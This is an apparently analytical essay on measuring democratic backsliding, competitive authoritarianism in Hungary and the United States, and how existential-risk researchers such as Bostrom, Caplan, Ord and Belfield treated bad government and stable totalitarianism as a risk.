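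The outcome of the midterms suggests a healthy democracy, but an expert who also counted the threats to election workers might give a lower score. Whether to measure democracy by outcomes or by expert judgement is also central to a wider dispute about whether the world has become less democratic at all.

Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, compared expert indices that show democratic decline with indicators of electoral competition, constraints on the executive and media freedom that need little or no judgement. These indicators showed little sign of backsliding over the previous decade. For example, if more leaders were successfully tilting elections, ruling parties should be losing less often or winning by more, but Little and Meng found neither.

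*Measuring Democratic Backsliding* considers two explanations for the fall in expert scores. The experts may have become biased, or leaders may have switched to subtler methods that only an expert would notice. Experts who had always been too harsh would produce low scores but no downward trend, so for bias to explain the fall, they must have become more pessimistic over time, perhaps because of alarming news coverage and one another's warnings. Little and Meng do not claim to have proved that this happened. They say that they cannot rule out a decline visible only to expert judgement, but that the existing evidence does not justify asserting one.

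V-Dem scholars replied that the answer depends on how one defines and measures democracy. Indices based on different ideas of democracy capture different parts of a political system, so they can disagree about trends without any of them being biased. This argument is persuasive for the kind of backsliding that Bermeo described, in which leaders change the rules lawfully and one at a time. The rate at which incumbents lose does not show whether a legislature has stopped investigating the president. It may also fail to reveal tilted elections, because leaders have most reason to tilt a contest when they are becoming unpopular, and the two effects on the rate can cancel out.

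Little and Meng suggested that many expert coders are based in the United States and hear the same warnings about democratic decline. Freedom House's response, *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* (Gorokhovskaia 2024), disputes that this describes its analysts.

The most useful contribution is *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), which uses observable facts to predict the scores of three well-known democracy indices. The predictions show roughly what the experts' scores would be if they followed those facts alone. The predicted decline starts later and is milder than in some of the original indices, and the average country's score stays flat or falls modestly at most. Freedom House's scores matched recent facts least well. The method can only detect changes that leave an observable trace, so it probably understates subtle backsliding, but its results make the steepest estimates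 of global decline hard to defend.

### Do the experts lean to one side?

Conservative critics say the raters are left-leaning academics who mark down governments they dislike. Liberty Nation's *Experts Say Democracy Is Eroding but Their Bias Is Showing* points out that V-Dem receives some of its funding from George Soros's Open Society Foundations. That funding is a reason to check V-Dem's scores, but it does not show that any of them are wrong.

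Bright Line Watch's own data provide better evidence of expert bias. *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026) reports that the group's expert ratings of American democracy dropped after US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. A president who acts abroad without Congress arguably weakens democracy at home, but the drop also looks like experts' general disapproval affecting their ratings. Bright Line Watch adjusts some of its experts' forecasts when it reports them, because past forecasts have been too pessimistic.

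Other results don't fit the charge well, because the experts were not unusually harsh compared with the public. In July 2026, Republicans in the public gave American democracy an average rating of 59, almost the same as the experts' 60, while Democrats gave it 50. Republicans and experts may have given similar ratings for different reasons, since only 25% of Republicans thought elections were free of pervasive fraud, compared with 81% of the experts.

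V-Dem's scores outside the United States do not follow a simple left-right pattern. It classes Mexico, which a left-wing party has governed since 2018, as an electoral autocracy, though one close to the line between autocracy and democracy. It also records a decline in Bolivia under the socialist Evo Morales and gives Venezuela and Nicaragua some of the lowest scores in the world. Raters could still be biased about Trump specifically, and V-Dem's statistical model could not remove that bias if most raters of the United States shared it.

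### What survives the dispute

Little and Meng (2024) write in their closing reply, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, that everyone in the debate agrees democracy is eroding or breaking down in at least some countries. The disagreement is about the world average, and there the sceptics have a good case. Even V-Dem's country average has fallen only from 0.41 to about 0.37, and part of that fall could come from experts as a group becoming slightly stricter in their scoring.

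The world average is also the least relevant figure for existential risk, which depends mostly on a few powerful states. The useful evidence for those states is each one's record, including court rulings, dismissals, spending decisions and election results, which readers can check without relying on a democracy score.

For the United States, that record supports the conclusion that checks on the president really weakened in 2025, since every index moved in the same direction and the Supreme Court removed one of the checks. It does not settle whether the loss was nearer 3% or 24%. V-Dem's experts will rate American elections again for 2026, and a Democratic Congress takes office in January 2027. If the score for legislative constraints then rises sharply, part of the 2025 fall was due to which party controlled Congress rather than to lasting damage to the institution.

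## How did existential-risk researchers think about bad government?

The researchers who founded the study of existential risk worried about a worldwide tyranny that never ends, which is far more extreme than the usual fall in democracy scores of hundredths of a point a year. Because of how they defined their subject, their main texts on such a tyranny, which date from 2002 to 2024, contain little about elected leaders who weaken courts or tilt elections.

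### Two bad world governments

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted hazards by how many people they affect and how badly. Existential risks were both global and "terminal", or beyond recovery. A disaster was "endurable" if people could eventually recover from it or learn to cope. One example was a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade, which Bostrom called extremely horrible, stressing that "endurable" did not mean acceptable.

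Bad government appears twice in Bostrom's list of existential risks. In one scenario, a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement comes to rule the world, halts technological progress and uses surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt. In the other, which Bostrom called a "repressive totalitarian global regime", technology advances, but an intolerant and stable world government allows only a small part of the good that an advanced civilisation could achieve. Each entry is only a paragraph or two long. Bostrom suggests only one way the repressive regime could arise, through a small group that controls the first superintelligence.

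Later, among his recommendations, Bostrom described peace, international cooperation and the "cultivation of traditions that help democracies prosper" as worthwhile in almost any scenario. But he added in a footnote that money is limited, and that a million dollars could make a vast difference to research on existential risk but would do very little for world peace.

This is an early version of the neglectedness argument, and it applies to democracy as much as to peace. It is a good reason for a small field not to spend its money on general support for democracy, but a weaker reason not to study whether failing democracies handle dangerous technologies worse, which a few researchers could have done cheaply.

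### What ended past totalitarian regimes

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, discussed the idea much more fully in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones did not last long. Caplan asked whether such regimes are bound to fail or humanity was lucky. If they are bound to fail, totalitarianism probably does not count as a global catastrophic risk.

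Caplan thought that totalitarian regimes had ended mostly through luck. Nazi Germany fell only because it lost the war. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy, so a more cautious Hitler would probably have ruled for life. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their systems softened only under new leaders. Nikita Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised Chinese farming. Mikhail Gorbachev's moderate reforms snowballed until the Soviet Union broke up.

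Caplan argued that these leaders changed course because they had stopped believing in communism, not because it had become unworkable. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. In his account, the new leaders could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to see this firsthand.

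A regime can protect its officials from such comparisons by isolating itself, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But it then cannot borrow ideas from abroad, and it may fall so far behind that other countries can remove it at little risk. Totalitarian rulers therefore have to choose between contact with the outside world, which corrupts their successors, and isolation, which weakens their state.

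The evidence for this is thin, as Caplan admitted, because the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc counts as roughly one observation. He also played down the Soviet economy's stagnation, which gave Gorbachev a reason to reform. The dilemma remains despite this objection, because stagnation is most dangerous to a state whose rivals are growing faster.

### How a tyranny could last

Caplan then looked for developments that would let a regime escape the dilemma. He thought the main threat to a regime came from secret sceptics inside the party, whom brain scans or genetic tests might one day identify before they rose to the top. Life extension could postpone the succession problem indefinitely. He thought better surveillance cameras would add little, because the later Soviet Union had kept its people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. Caplan accepted that fax machines and photocopiers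 had helped dissidents behind the Iron Curtain, but thought this was a poor guide to the effects of future technology.

World government would be even more useful to a totalitarian regime. With no other countries, leaders would have no evidence that a better life was possible, no foreign army could overthrow them, and economic stagnation would not endanger their rule. A world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would be almost as stable.

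Caplan expected countries to unite gradually, through bodies such as the European Union or a global environmental agency. Fear of catastrophe could speed this up, and he warned that "overblown doomsday worries" might lead to the tyranny that people should fear. This directly challenged other existential-risk researchers such as Bostrom, whose 2002 paper had recommended an integrated international security system, better surveillance technology and, as a last resort, force against states that refused to control a dangerous technology.

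Bostrom had suggested that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one. Caplan replied in a footnote to his chapter that any world government would begin democratically, and that the danger lay in what it might become once no free country remained outside it. His central scenario is therefore democratic backsliding on a world scale, although he does not examine how democracies decay, beyond warning about radical movements that demand great sacrifices.

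When Caplan previewed the chapter on an Econlib blog (2005), a reader named Roger McKinney raised this gap. McKinney wrote that democracies are fragile, and that people may give up freedom for relief from disorder and then find that the new ruler has installed friendly judges. About ten years later, Bermeo described much the same use of the courts in Turkey.

### The 5% estimate

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. He also described how this estimate would change under various assumptions.

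| Assumption | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries does not fall in a thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

Caplan presented these numbers as guesses that would make disagreements clearer, and they make a problem in his argument easier to see. If a single world state carries a 25% risk, an overall risk of 5% means the chance of such a state is at most 20%. But the chapter describes world government as likely to emerge over a few centuries. If "likely" means better than even, the overall risk should be above 12.5%.

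The 5% also covers ten centuries, which comes to about 0.5% a century if spread evenly. Caplan did not think world government was a realistic threat in the near future. In a 2008 Econlib post, he said he had never lost a night's sleep over the scenario and that nuclear war was the only risk in the book that gave him pause.

### Bad governance as a response to danger

In February 2015, the Global Challenges Foundation's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* gave a longer list of threats, with bad government as its own category. Its main authors were Dennis Pamlin of the foundation and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, and they thank Ord among many contributors in the full report. The twelfth entry, "Future Bad Global Governance", covers the possibility that global institutions will adopt destructive policies in response to the other eleven threats.

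Caplan had feared much the same thing and therefore wanted to keep many competing governments, but the foundation believed that humanity could not solve its greatest problems without an international body that had the power to make decisions.

Pamlin and Armstrong also used a looser test than Bostrom. They reserved "infinite impact" for the end of all human life or a collapse into great suffering with no recovery, and thought none of the twelve risks was likely to cause this directly. A risk qualified if it could destabilise society so badly that such an outcome might follow, which resembles Ord's later idea of a risk factor. But the governance entry covered only global institutions, and the list did not include the decline of national democracies.

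### Ord's version of permanence

In *The Precipice*, Ord used the term "enforced dystopia" for a tyranny that its subjects do not want. Hitler and Stalin showed that a regime could become an imperial superpower while keeping extreme control over its own people. Ord doubted that either had the means to make such rule last, and was unsure that either wanted to rule the whole world. New technology could help rulers detect dissent, though it could also help rebels. Ord saw a credible chance that the balance would shift towards the rulers.

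Ord also made the test of permanence more precise, in a passage quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. He counts a dystopia as an existential catastrophe if, when it ends, humanity is much more likely than before to go extinct or collapse, and less likely to fulfil its potential. It does not have to last for millions of years or be impossible to escape. A century of tyranny that ruined humanity's prospects would count, but five centuries followed by a full recovery would not.

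### The 80,000 Hours calculation

Benjamin Hilton wrote 80,000 Hours' first profile of the problem. The organisation, part of the effective altruism movement, gives careers advice. In 2022 Hilton knew of nobody working on the problem full-time. Hilton thought the risk was much lower than Caplan's 5%, because most long-lasting tyrannies would not last forever. However, Caplan's estimate was for a regime lasting at least a thousand years, so the two were partly estimating different things.

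In 2024 Stephen Clare wrote a longer version, which 80,000 Hours published under the same title. For stable totalitarianism to ruin the future, Clare argued, a totalitarian regime must emerge, dominate all or much of the world, and entrench itself indefinitely. Clare then made a rough estimate for the next century:

- Future technology, particularly AI, makes entrenchment possible: 25%
- A leader or group tries to use it for that purpose: 25%
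- They gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed: 5%

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.003125

This is about 0.3%, or one in 320, which is not far below the 0.5% a century that Caplan's estimate implies.

Clare's calculation has no separate step for the emergence of a totalitarian regime. Citing V-Dem's data on how many countries are still autocracies, Clare expected such regimes to exist for at least decades. Backsliding could still change the other numbers. If more of the leading technological powers became autocracies, more leaders could attempt entrenchment. Raising the chance of an attempt from 25% to 30% would raise the total to 0.375%. The 5% chance of success assumes that the rest of the world would resist, and much of that resistance would have to come from democracies. If their weakness doubled the chance of success, the total would double to about 0.6%.

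Near the end of the profile, Clare briefly discussed backsliding and recommended protecting democratic institutions. Clare called backsliding politicised and hard to measure, but real and at least "a trend worth monitoring". Clare also did not require a totalitarian regime to be global. A totalitarian party that took over one of today's great powers and entrenched itself could control a significant share of humanity's future. Clare thought this might be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future.

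80,000 Hours ranked stable totalitarianism as an "emerging challenge", below the top priorities on its list of world problems, because of the number of unlikely steps involved.

### Why permanence was the test

The EA Forum's topic page states the usual rule that totalitarianism could be an existential risk only if it were both global and stable. The case for this rule depends on how long the future might be. If humanity could survive for another million years, a century-long tyranny would take up one ten-thousandth of that time, while a permanent one would take up nearly all of it. If every year counts equally, preventing the century-long tyranny for certain is worth about as much as reducing the chance of the permanent one by 0.01 percentage points.

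Another reason, according to Bostrom, is that societies have learned to manage wars, epidemics and dangerous animals by trial and error, but cannot learn this way from a disaster that allows no second attempt. By contrast, Germany could rebuild its democracy after 1945, and people elsewhere could study what had gone wrong.

Both arguments are strong if future people matter as much as people alive now. They are less persuasive to someone who gives more weight to the present, or who doubts that anyone can influence events so far ahead. They can also sound callous. Bostrom described even the worst past catastrophes, including both world wars, as "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole, while calling them tragic for the people affected. Hilton added that any long-lasting totalitarianism would cause immense suffering and be worth substantial effort to avoid.

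### What a temporary regime can do

The test of permanence works well for defining existential catastrophe but is less useful for deciding which political conditions to study, because a risk factor need not be permanent.

Caplan argued in a 2008 chapter that totalitarian regimes have an "indirect cost of amplifying other risks". A few leaders make all the decisions, and their subordinates are afraid to bring them bad news because a warning can look like disloyalty. Stalin, for example, ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But Stalin also developed nuclear weapons very quickly by giving them priority over the rest of the economy. Caplan concluded that such regimes are worse at foreseeing disasters, though in some ways better equipped to deal with those they take seriously.

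Caplan gave this point only two paragraphs and applied it only to totalitarian states. In a weakened democracy, leaders who dismiss inspectors or punish critics might cause a milder version of the same problem, but none of these texts examined whether they do.

The omission matters because temporarily worse government would add as much risk as Clare's whole scenario if it raised total existential risk from Ord's guess of 16.7% to 17%. Clare's and Ord's estimates are personal guesses, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale and does not show that backsliding has an effect that large. A short-lived government could still add to the risk, because a nuclear crisis can be over in two weeks, and a government only has to be in power for that long to mishandle it.

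## What lies between democracy and totalitarianism?

Most autocracies that have emerged since the Cold War hold elections that the opposition has some chance of winning. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way named this kind of government "competitive authoritarianism" in 2002, the same year Bostrom published his list of existential risks. The term spread widely in political science, but existential-risk researchers rarely used it and wrote mostly about totalitarianism.

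### Real but unfair

Levitsky and Way's *Competitive Authoritarianism* (2010) defines competitive authoritarian regimes as civilian regimes with formal democratic institutions that people widely regard as the main way to gain power, but where incumbents' abuse of the state gives them a significant advantage over their opponents. Competition is therefore "real but unfair". By their count, 33 countries had such a regime in 1995, more than had full democracies in the developing and post-communist world.

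A regime is fully authoritarian if the opposition has no viable legal way to compete for executive power. A regime stops being a democracy if the incumbents' abuse of the state violates at least one of three conditions: free elections, broad civil liberties and a reasonably level playing field.

| | Democracy | Competitive authoritarianism | Full authoritarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | Virtually no fraud or intimidation | Major opponents can usually run; some fraud or intimidation is common | None, or the result is never in doubt |
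| Civil liberties | Violations are rare and do not hinder the opposition much | Critics operate openly but face harassment, lawsuits and sometimes arrest | Much of the opposition is underground or in exile |
| Playing field | Incumbents have modest advantages | Incumbents use the state to gain large ones | There is no real contest to tilt |

Fraud alone does not make a regime fully authoritarian. In Serbia in 2000 and Ukraine in 2004, it accounted for about 10% of the vote, which was enough to change the result without making voting pointless.

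Every government gains something from holding office, so Levitsky and Way call the playing field uneven only when incumbents widely abuse state institutions for partisan ends and the abuse both systematically favours them and seriously handicaps the opposition's ability to organise and compete. Mexico's 1994 election, for example, was technically clean, but the ruling party admitted spending 13 times as much as the two main opposition parties combined. Levitsky and Way note that individual races for the US Congress are lopsided too, but do not count this against American democracy because incumbents of both parties benefit.

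Many of these governments use the courts to repress critics, enforcing ordinary laws selectively. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who owned Russia's largest oil company, went to prison on tax charges after starting to finance opposition groups in 2003. In Croatia, independent newspapers had faced more than 230 government-sponsored libel suits by 1997. Such cases deter many more people than they punish, because anyone thinking of funding the opposition or publishing a critical story can see the risk.

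Levitsky and Way's original article described four arenas in which the opposition can still challenge the government: elections, the legislature, the courts and the media. Elections matter most, and in Malaysia in 2018 the opposition won one against a coalition that had ruled for more than half a century and controlled virtually all the traditional media. Opponents can also use the legislature as a public platform and occasionally win a majority there, judges whom the government has not captured can rule against it, and independent newspapers can expose its scandals. If incumbents close these arenas, they risk protest at home and isolation abroad, but if they leave them open, they may lose power.

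### Hungary after 2010

Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and its small ally won about 53% of the vote in 2010 and just over two-thirds of the seats, enough to change the constitution without anyone else's consent. They passed a new constitution in 2011 with no opposition votes. They also enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15 and changed the nomination rules so that their majority could choose new members.

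A new electoral law cut parliament from 386 seats to 199, gave more weight to single-member districts and abolished the second round of voting. Without a second round, opponents who had split their votes could no longer unite behind the strongest challenger. This suited Fidesz because the opposition was divided between the Socialists on the left and Jobbik on the far right. In 2014 Fidesz won about 45% of the vote and again took two-thirds of the seats.

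The government also used its control of election administration. In Michigan Public's *Concerns over autocracy in the U.S. continue to grow* (2026), Princeton sociologist Kim Scheppele recalls that in 2014 it told Hungarian voters in Britain to go to one polling place, then switched to another on Election Day. She says that this disenfranchised almost all of them and that most opposed Orbán. These voters were a tiny part of the electorate, so the incident is evidence of the government's methods but does little to explain its victory.

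Control of the civil service made much of this easier. Orbán's government stripped public employees of key job protections, fired thousands and replaced them with Fidesz members, according to Levitsky and Way's *The Path to American Authoritarianism* (2025).

The takeover of Origo, Hungary's most-read news website, shows how Orbán's government used patronage to control the media. *The Price of American Authoritarianism* (Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt, 2026) describes how the government used its power over licences and contracts to persuade Origo's owner, the telecoms company Magyar Telekom, to fire the site's editor. The company later put Origo up for sale, and a firm with ties to Orbán outbid its competitors using money from government-allied banks. Origo then stopped criticising the government, as did more than 500 other outlets that Orbán loyalists came to own, so the government didn't need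 to censor them.

Orbán's defenders have a reasonable reply to parts of this account. Fidesz won its first two-thirds majority under rules that its rivals had accepted, and the constitution it replaced was a heavily amended text from 1949, when Hungary was becoming a communist state. In 2022 it won about 54% of the vote against a united opposition, so its popularity was real. But a party that popular did not need to capture the courts or the press to win, and voters who saw mostly favorable coverage could not easily judge its record. Orbán lost office in a landslide in April 2026.

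### Has the United States crossed the line?

In early 2025 Levitsky and Way predicted that American democracy would probably break down during Trump's second term, meaning that it would no longer meet the standard criteria for liberal democracy. They expected competitive authoritarianism rather than dictatorship, and thought Republicans could still lose in 2028. A year later, writing with the Harvard political scientist Daniel Ziblatt, they concluded that their prediction had come true, and that the change had been faster and greater than in the first year under Orbán, Erdoğan, Chávez or Modi.

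Their main evidence is that the administration replaced professional officials at the Justice Department, the FBI and other agencies with loyalists, who then opened or threatened investigations into dozens of the president's opponents. They also describe a change in behavior outside government. Large, top-tier law firms represented the plaintiffs in roughly 75% of lawsuits against Trump's executive orders in his first term but only 15% in 2025. This drop may overstate the firms' retreat, because there were many more such lawsuits in 2025 and keeping the same share would have required far more work.

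Levitsky and Way's *Competitive Authoritarianism in America* (October 2026) scores the United States on the eleven criteria they used for 35 earlier regimes. They find the country comparable to Orbán's Hungary, though far milder than Russia or Serbia in the 1990s. They consider the regime unlikely to last because American wealth, business and civil society are too large for a government to control.

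The fullest scholarly objection is American Affairs' *Authoritarianism, Reform, or Capture?* (2025), which accuses Levitsky and Way of "conceptual stretching", or widening a term until it loses its precision. The essay points out that governments of this type control the counting of votes, dominate the media and harass or jail their opponents, whereas American newspapers and television mostly scrutinise the administration aggressively and opposition politicians campaign freely. It also cites Levitsky and Way's own earlier statement that judges, federalism and a professional military would constrain Trump. The essay calls a system with those constraints and elections whose outcome is uncertain a democracy. It recommends studying "state capture", in which powerful private interests bend public institutions for their own benefit, as Elon Musk's role in government might have allowed.

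This was a strong reply to the forecast, but the essay dates from June 2025, before much of the evidence that Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt later cited. It also argues that Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt violated rights or dominated the other branches without ending democracy. Levitsky and Way accept that earlier presidents abused their power, but argue that democratic standards have risen and that the United States of the 1950s would not meet today's.

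Others reject the label for different reasons. Kurt Weyland, a political scientist at the University of Texas who studies populism, told NPR in February 2026 that the American system was battered but still democratic. He noted that the comedian Jimmy Kimmel was soon back on the air after the administration had threatened his network's parent company. Jonathan Turley, a law professor, thought that the administration had legitimate complaints about liberal bias in universities and the news media, but that these did not justify all of its methods. *Trump is dismantling democracy at 'unprecedented' speed, global report finds* (Langfitt, 2026) reports that a White House spokeswoman called V-Dem "blatantly biased" in response to its report, and that Trump has said "I'm not a dictator". V-Dem's founding director, Staffan Lindberg, told NPR in February that the United States was already an electoral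 autocracy, but the institute's report a month later classed it as an electoral democracy for 2025.

The midterms were a partial test. Frances Lee, a political scientist who had predicted a normal election, describes the evidence in an interview, *What the midterm showed about American democracy* (Sides and Lee, 2026). Turnout was very high, and most of the losing candidates had conceded. In North Carolina, Republicans had redrawn the map to win 11 of the state's 14 House seats, but Democrats looked likely to hold 10 of them. *Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break* (McFaul, 2026) agrees with Levitsky and Way about how serious the danger had been, but McFaul believes the result has ended the threat.

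An opposition victory does not by itself refute the label. Levitsky and Way had noted a month earlier that opposition parties do win unfair elections, and an unpopular president can lose even with an unfair advantage. A better test is how much worse the opposition did than it would have done in a fair contest. Lee reports that Republican losses almost exactly matched the historical pattern for a president with an approval rating in the mid to upper 30s, which suggests that unfair conditions hurt Democrats little. Levitsky and Way's threshold requires a serious handicap, so the electoral case for the label now looks weak. Their evidence about prosecutors and regulators is much stronger, and the election has not undone any of those changes.

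### What the missing category hides

The main works on existential risk have no category for a regime like Orbán's, because Bostrom, Caplan and Ord focused on far more complete and lasting forms of control. A 2021 framework from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation linked to effective altruism, mentions competitive authoritarianism once, in a list of systems with little democracy. This literature therefore contains very little about what happens to a government's competence when its leaders merely want to stay in office.

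Democratic backsliding can change who works in government agencies. At the start of Trump's second term, about 4,000 of the more than two million federal employees were political appointees. Levitsky and Way wrote in 2025 that an order known as Schedule F could remove job protections from tens of thousands more, and that conservative groups had recruited and vetted as many as 54,000 potential replacements. Supporters see the order as a way to make officials answer to an elected president. Levitsky and Way were mainly worried about prosecutors and tax inspectors, but a rule that covers any "policy-advocating" job could also affect people who work on epidemics or nuclear safety.

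Experts who keep their jobs may become afraid to speak. The Republican senator Lisa Murkowski said of politicians' fear of retaliation, "We are all afraid." Levitsky and Way describe this as a collective action problem. A university president who avoids a fight with the government may be protecting the institution, but when hundreds do the same, the government loses most of its critics. Nobody can count the warnings people withhold. Levitsky and Way's examples come from politics, the media, law and universities, so it is a guess that virologists or weapons engineers would become equally cautious.

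Leaders may then make decisions on bad information. Beauchamp (2026), in *Trump's authoritarianism caused the Democratic tsunami*, argues that the Iran war and the tariffs resulted from a policymaking process built on "maximum deference to the president's wishes", and were not isolated mistakes. Caplan saw a much more severe form of this weakness in Stalin's government. Beauchamp was writing the day after the election, and the effect of deference is hard to separate from ordinary bad judgement. The United States also invaded Iraq on mistaken intelligence in 2003, when every index classed the US as a full democracy.

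Finally, an incumbent may not be able to lose safely. A leader who has used prosecutors against rivals, as Malawi's President Bingu wa Mutharika did when he had former president Bakili Muluzi arrested on corruption charges, has reason to expect the same treatment from the next government. Such leaders sometimes leave peacefully, as Malaysia's Najib Razak did after losing in 2018, but he later went to prison, which gives others a reason to stay. A leader who expects prison after an election defeat may take risks, at home or in a foreign crisis, that a leader expecting a comfortable retirement would not.

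### The case for a coarse scheme

Existential-risk researchers can reasonably reply that they left this category out because they wanted to know which governments might permanently destroy humanity's future. Competitive authoritarian regimes are unlikely candidates because their opponents can still win. More than a dozen of Levitsky and Way's 35 cases had lasted at least 15 years by 2010, but that is a very short time to researchers who think in millennia. The type also doesn't seem to be turning steadily into something worse worldwide, since Levitsky and Way (2020) counted 32 such regimes in 2019. With a finer scheme, researchers would also face political scientists' disputes over classification, as the argument over the United States shows.

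This defence does not apply to risk factors, because they need not be permanent. Researchers could directly study experts' fear of speaking or a leader's fear of prison without deciding whether a country deserves the label.

A coarse scheme also hides movement towards full autocracy. Levitsky and Way classed Russia as competitive authoritarian in the 1990s. Yeltsin's 1996 campaign spent at least 30 times what the rules allowed the opposition, but he still had to fight for re-election. By 2024 no serious opponent of Vladimir Putin could stand for president. Few scholars would have called Russia totalitarian in 1996, and many still would not in 2024. Both governments controlled thousands of nuclear weapons, and a scheme that only identifies totalitarianism could treat them as the same, even though only Yeltsin's had to worry about losing an election.

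## How did existential-risk researchers respond to Brexit and the 2016 US election?

People working on existential risk reacted to the 2016 US election within days, and several argued that it had made a global catastrophe more likely. Two of the field's main donors had already spent heavily to stop Trump from winning. But the main reports on catastrophic risk in these years listed much the same dangers as before and contained little about the health of democracies.

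### The first reactions

Haydn Belfield argued in detail in *President Trump as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (2016) that Trump had increased the risk of a global catastrophe, meaning an event that kills a tenth of the world's population or does similar damage. This is a lower bar than existential catastrophe. Belfield had recently worked at the Global Priorities Project, a joint venture of the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism, and posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum ten days after the US election.

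Belfield argued that Trump would probably raise international tension and encourage authoritarians, which would in turn raise the risks from nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and new technologies. He made this argument about risk factors more than three years before Ord's *The Precipice*. Trump had said, for example, that he might abandon alliances in Asia and the Middle East if allies did not pay more. Even if he never did, allies who doubted American protection would have more reason to build nuclear weapons, and each new nuclear state adds some chance of deliberate or accidental use.

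Belfield judged the risk of nuclear war more by Trump's character than by his statements, which conflicted. Trump had refused to rule out using nuclear weapons, but had also called them the biggest problem in the world. A US president faces no formal check on ordering a launch, and people close to the Cuban missile crisis had praised Kennedy's calm and restraint, which Belfield did not see in Trump. Belfield acknowledged that some Republicans admired Trump's pragmatism and that his threats might be campaign rhetoric, but thought people have to act on the risk they perceive until they know more.

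Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank, made a similar case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. GCRI's notice of the article, *Bulletin of Atomic Scientists: Trump and Global Catastrophic Risk*, lists the survival of American democracy as a concern, along with nuclear launch authority, conflict with Russia and China, and climate change. According to Quartz's *The experts agree*, Baum argued that uncertainty about Trump's intentions itself made a catastrophe more likely.

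In January 2017, the Bulletin moved its Doomsday Clock, a symbol of how close humanity is to destroying itself, 30 seconds closer to midnight. According to The Week's *Scientists say we're closer to the apocalypse*, the reasons were nuclear arsenals and climate change, and the Bulletin expected Trump to impede progress on both.

The absence of a nuclear war in Trump's first term is weak evidence about whether these warnings were right. If the normal chance of such a war were 1% a year and a reckless president doubled it to 2%, the chance of getting through four years without one would fall only from about 96% to 92%, so a safe term would be likely either way.

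Belfield's predictions about pandemics are easier to check. Belfield expected less cooperation with the World Health Organization (WHO), disregard for scientific advice and perhaps an order to keep most vaccines in the United States. In July 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, Trump gave notice that the country would leave the WHO, and a reader commented the next month that the section was "eerily close". But Belfield did not foresee that the same administration would fund the unusually fast development of vaccines.

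### The case that Trump lowered the risk

Some readers thought Belfield was wrong even about the direction of the effect. The chance of a nuclear war depends on how often crises happen and how likely each one is to end in war:

Pr(war) = Pr(crisis) × Pr(war | crisis)

Belfield's worries about temperament mainly concern the chance that a crisis leads to war, rather than the chance that one occurs. One commenter replied that Hillary Clinton was much more hostile to Russia, so a crisis was more likely if she won, and another pointed to the risk of war over a no-fly zone in Syria. If Clinton's presidency had a 4% chance of a crisis and a 10% chance that it would lead to war, the total risk would be 0.4%. If Trump were half as likely to have a crisis but twice as likely to mishandle it, the total risk would be the same.

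Belfield had already considered a version of this argument, in which Trump lowers tension by making deals with Russia and China and ignoring their human rights records. Belfield rejected it because territorial concessions tend to embolden expansionist dictatorships and make other countries less willing to cooperate. The disagreement was therefore about how the two countries would respond, and neither side had much evidence about that.

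Another commenter argued, much as Caplan had, that Trump made a global totalitarian government less likely, because an isolationist president would slow the growth of agreements between governments. By the same reasoning, Brexit would have been mildly reassuring, since Caplan had named the European Union as a possible step towards world government.

One respondent called this a strange thing to worry about when the world was so far from having a single government. Another thought Trump was more likely to join Russia and China in an "axis of authoritarianism". The exchange shows why the field had no obvious common view of populist shocks. Researchers who feared a world state could welcome a retreat from international institutions, while those who thought humanity needed such institutions to survive had reason to fear it.

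### How safe was American democracy?

Belfield set aside most domestic policy because it did not seem to pose a global risk. The essay discusses the danger to American democracy but calls it "some small risk". Belfield argued that Trump would face opposition from Republicans, the states and the courts if he tried to become a dictator, and that American institutions had already survived the Civil War, the Great Depression and Nixon.

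A commenter replied on 24 November that this gave the institutions too much credit. Both parties had let power drift to the presidency for decades, and Trump's party would control both houses of Congress. He could use regulators to pressure news media owners. If he ignored a Supreme Court ruling and had Congress and the military behind him, nobody could make him comply. Even if Trump did none of this, he could break unwritten rules that would otherwise have restrained a later president.

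Later events support parts of both accounts. Courts and state officials, including Republicans, refused to help Trump overturn the 2020 election, much as Belfield had expected. But the commenter, writing within three weeks of the 2016 election, came closer to what V-Dem's experts recorded in 2025, when the largest loss was in Congress's checks on a president of its own party. The commenter was describing backsliding, while Belfield mostly considered whether Trump would set up a dictatorship.

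### Brexit and the new nationalism

Belfield mentions Brexit only in passing, mainly as evidence that Marine Le Pen could plausibly win the French presidency in 2017, since Leave and Trump had each won around half the vote. Le Pen wanted to leave the EU, the euro and NATO, and Belfield feared that the EU might then fall apart, leaving its members poorer, more distracted and less able to cooperate against shared threats. Le Pen reached the second round but lost by about two to one.

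Belfield did not ask whether Brexit itself would have similar effects on a smaller scale, for example on European cooperation over dangerous research.

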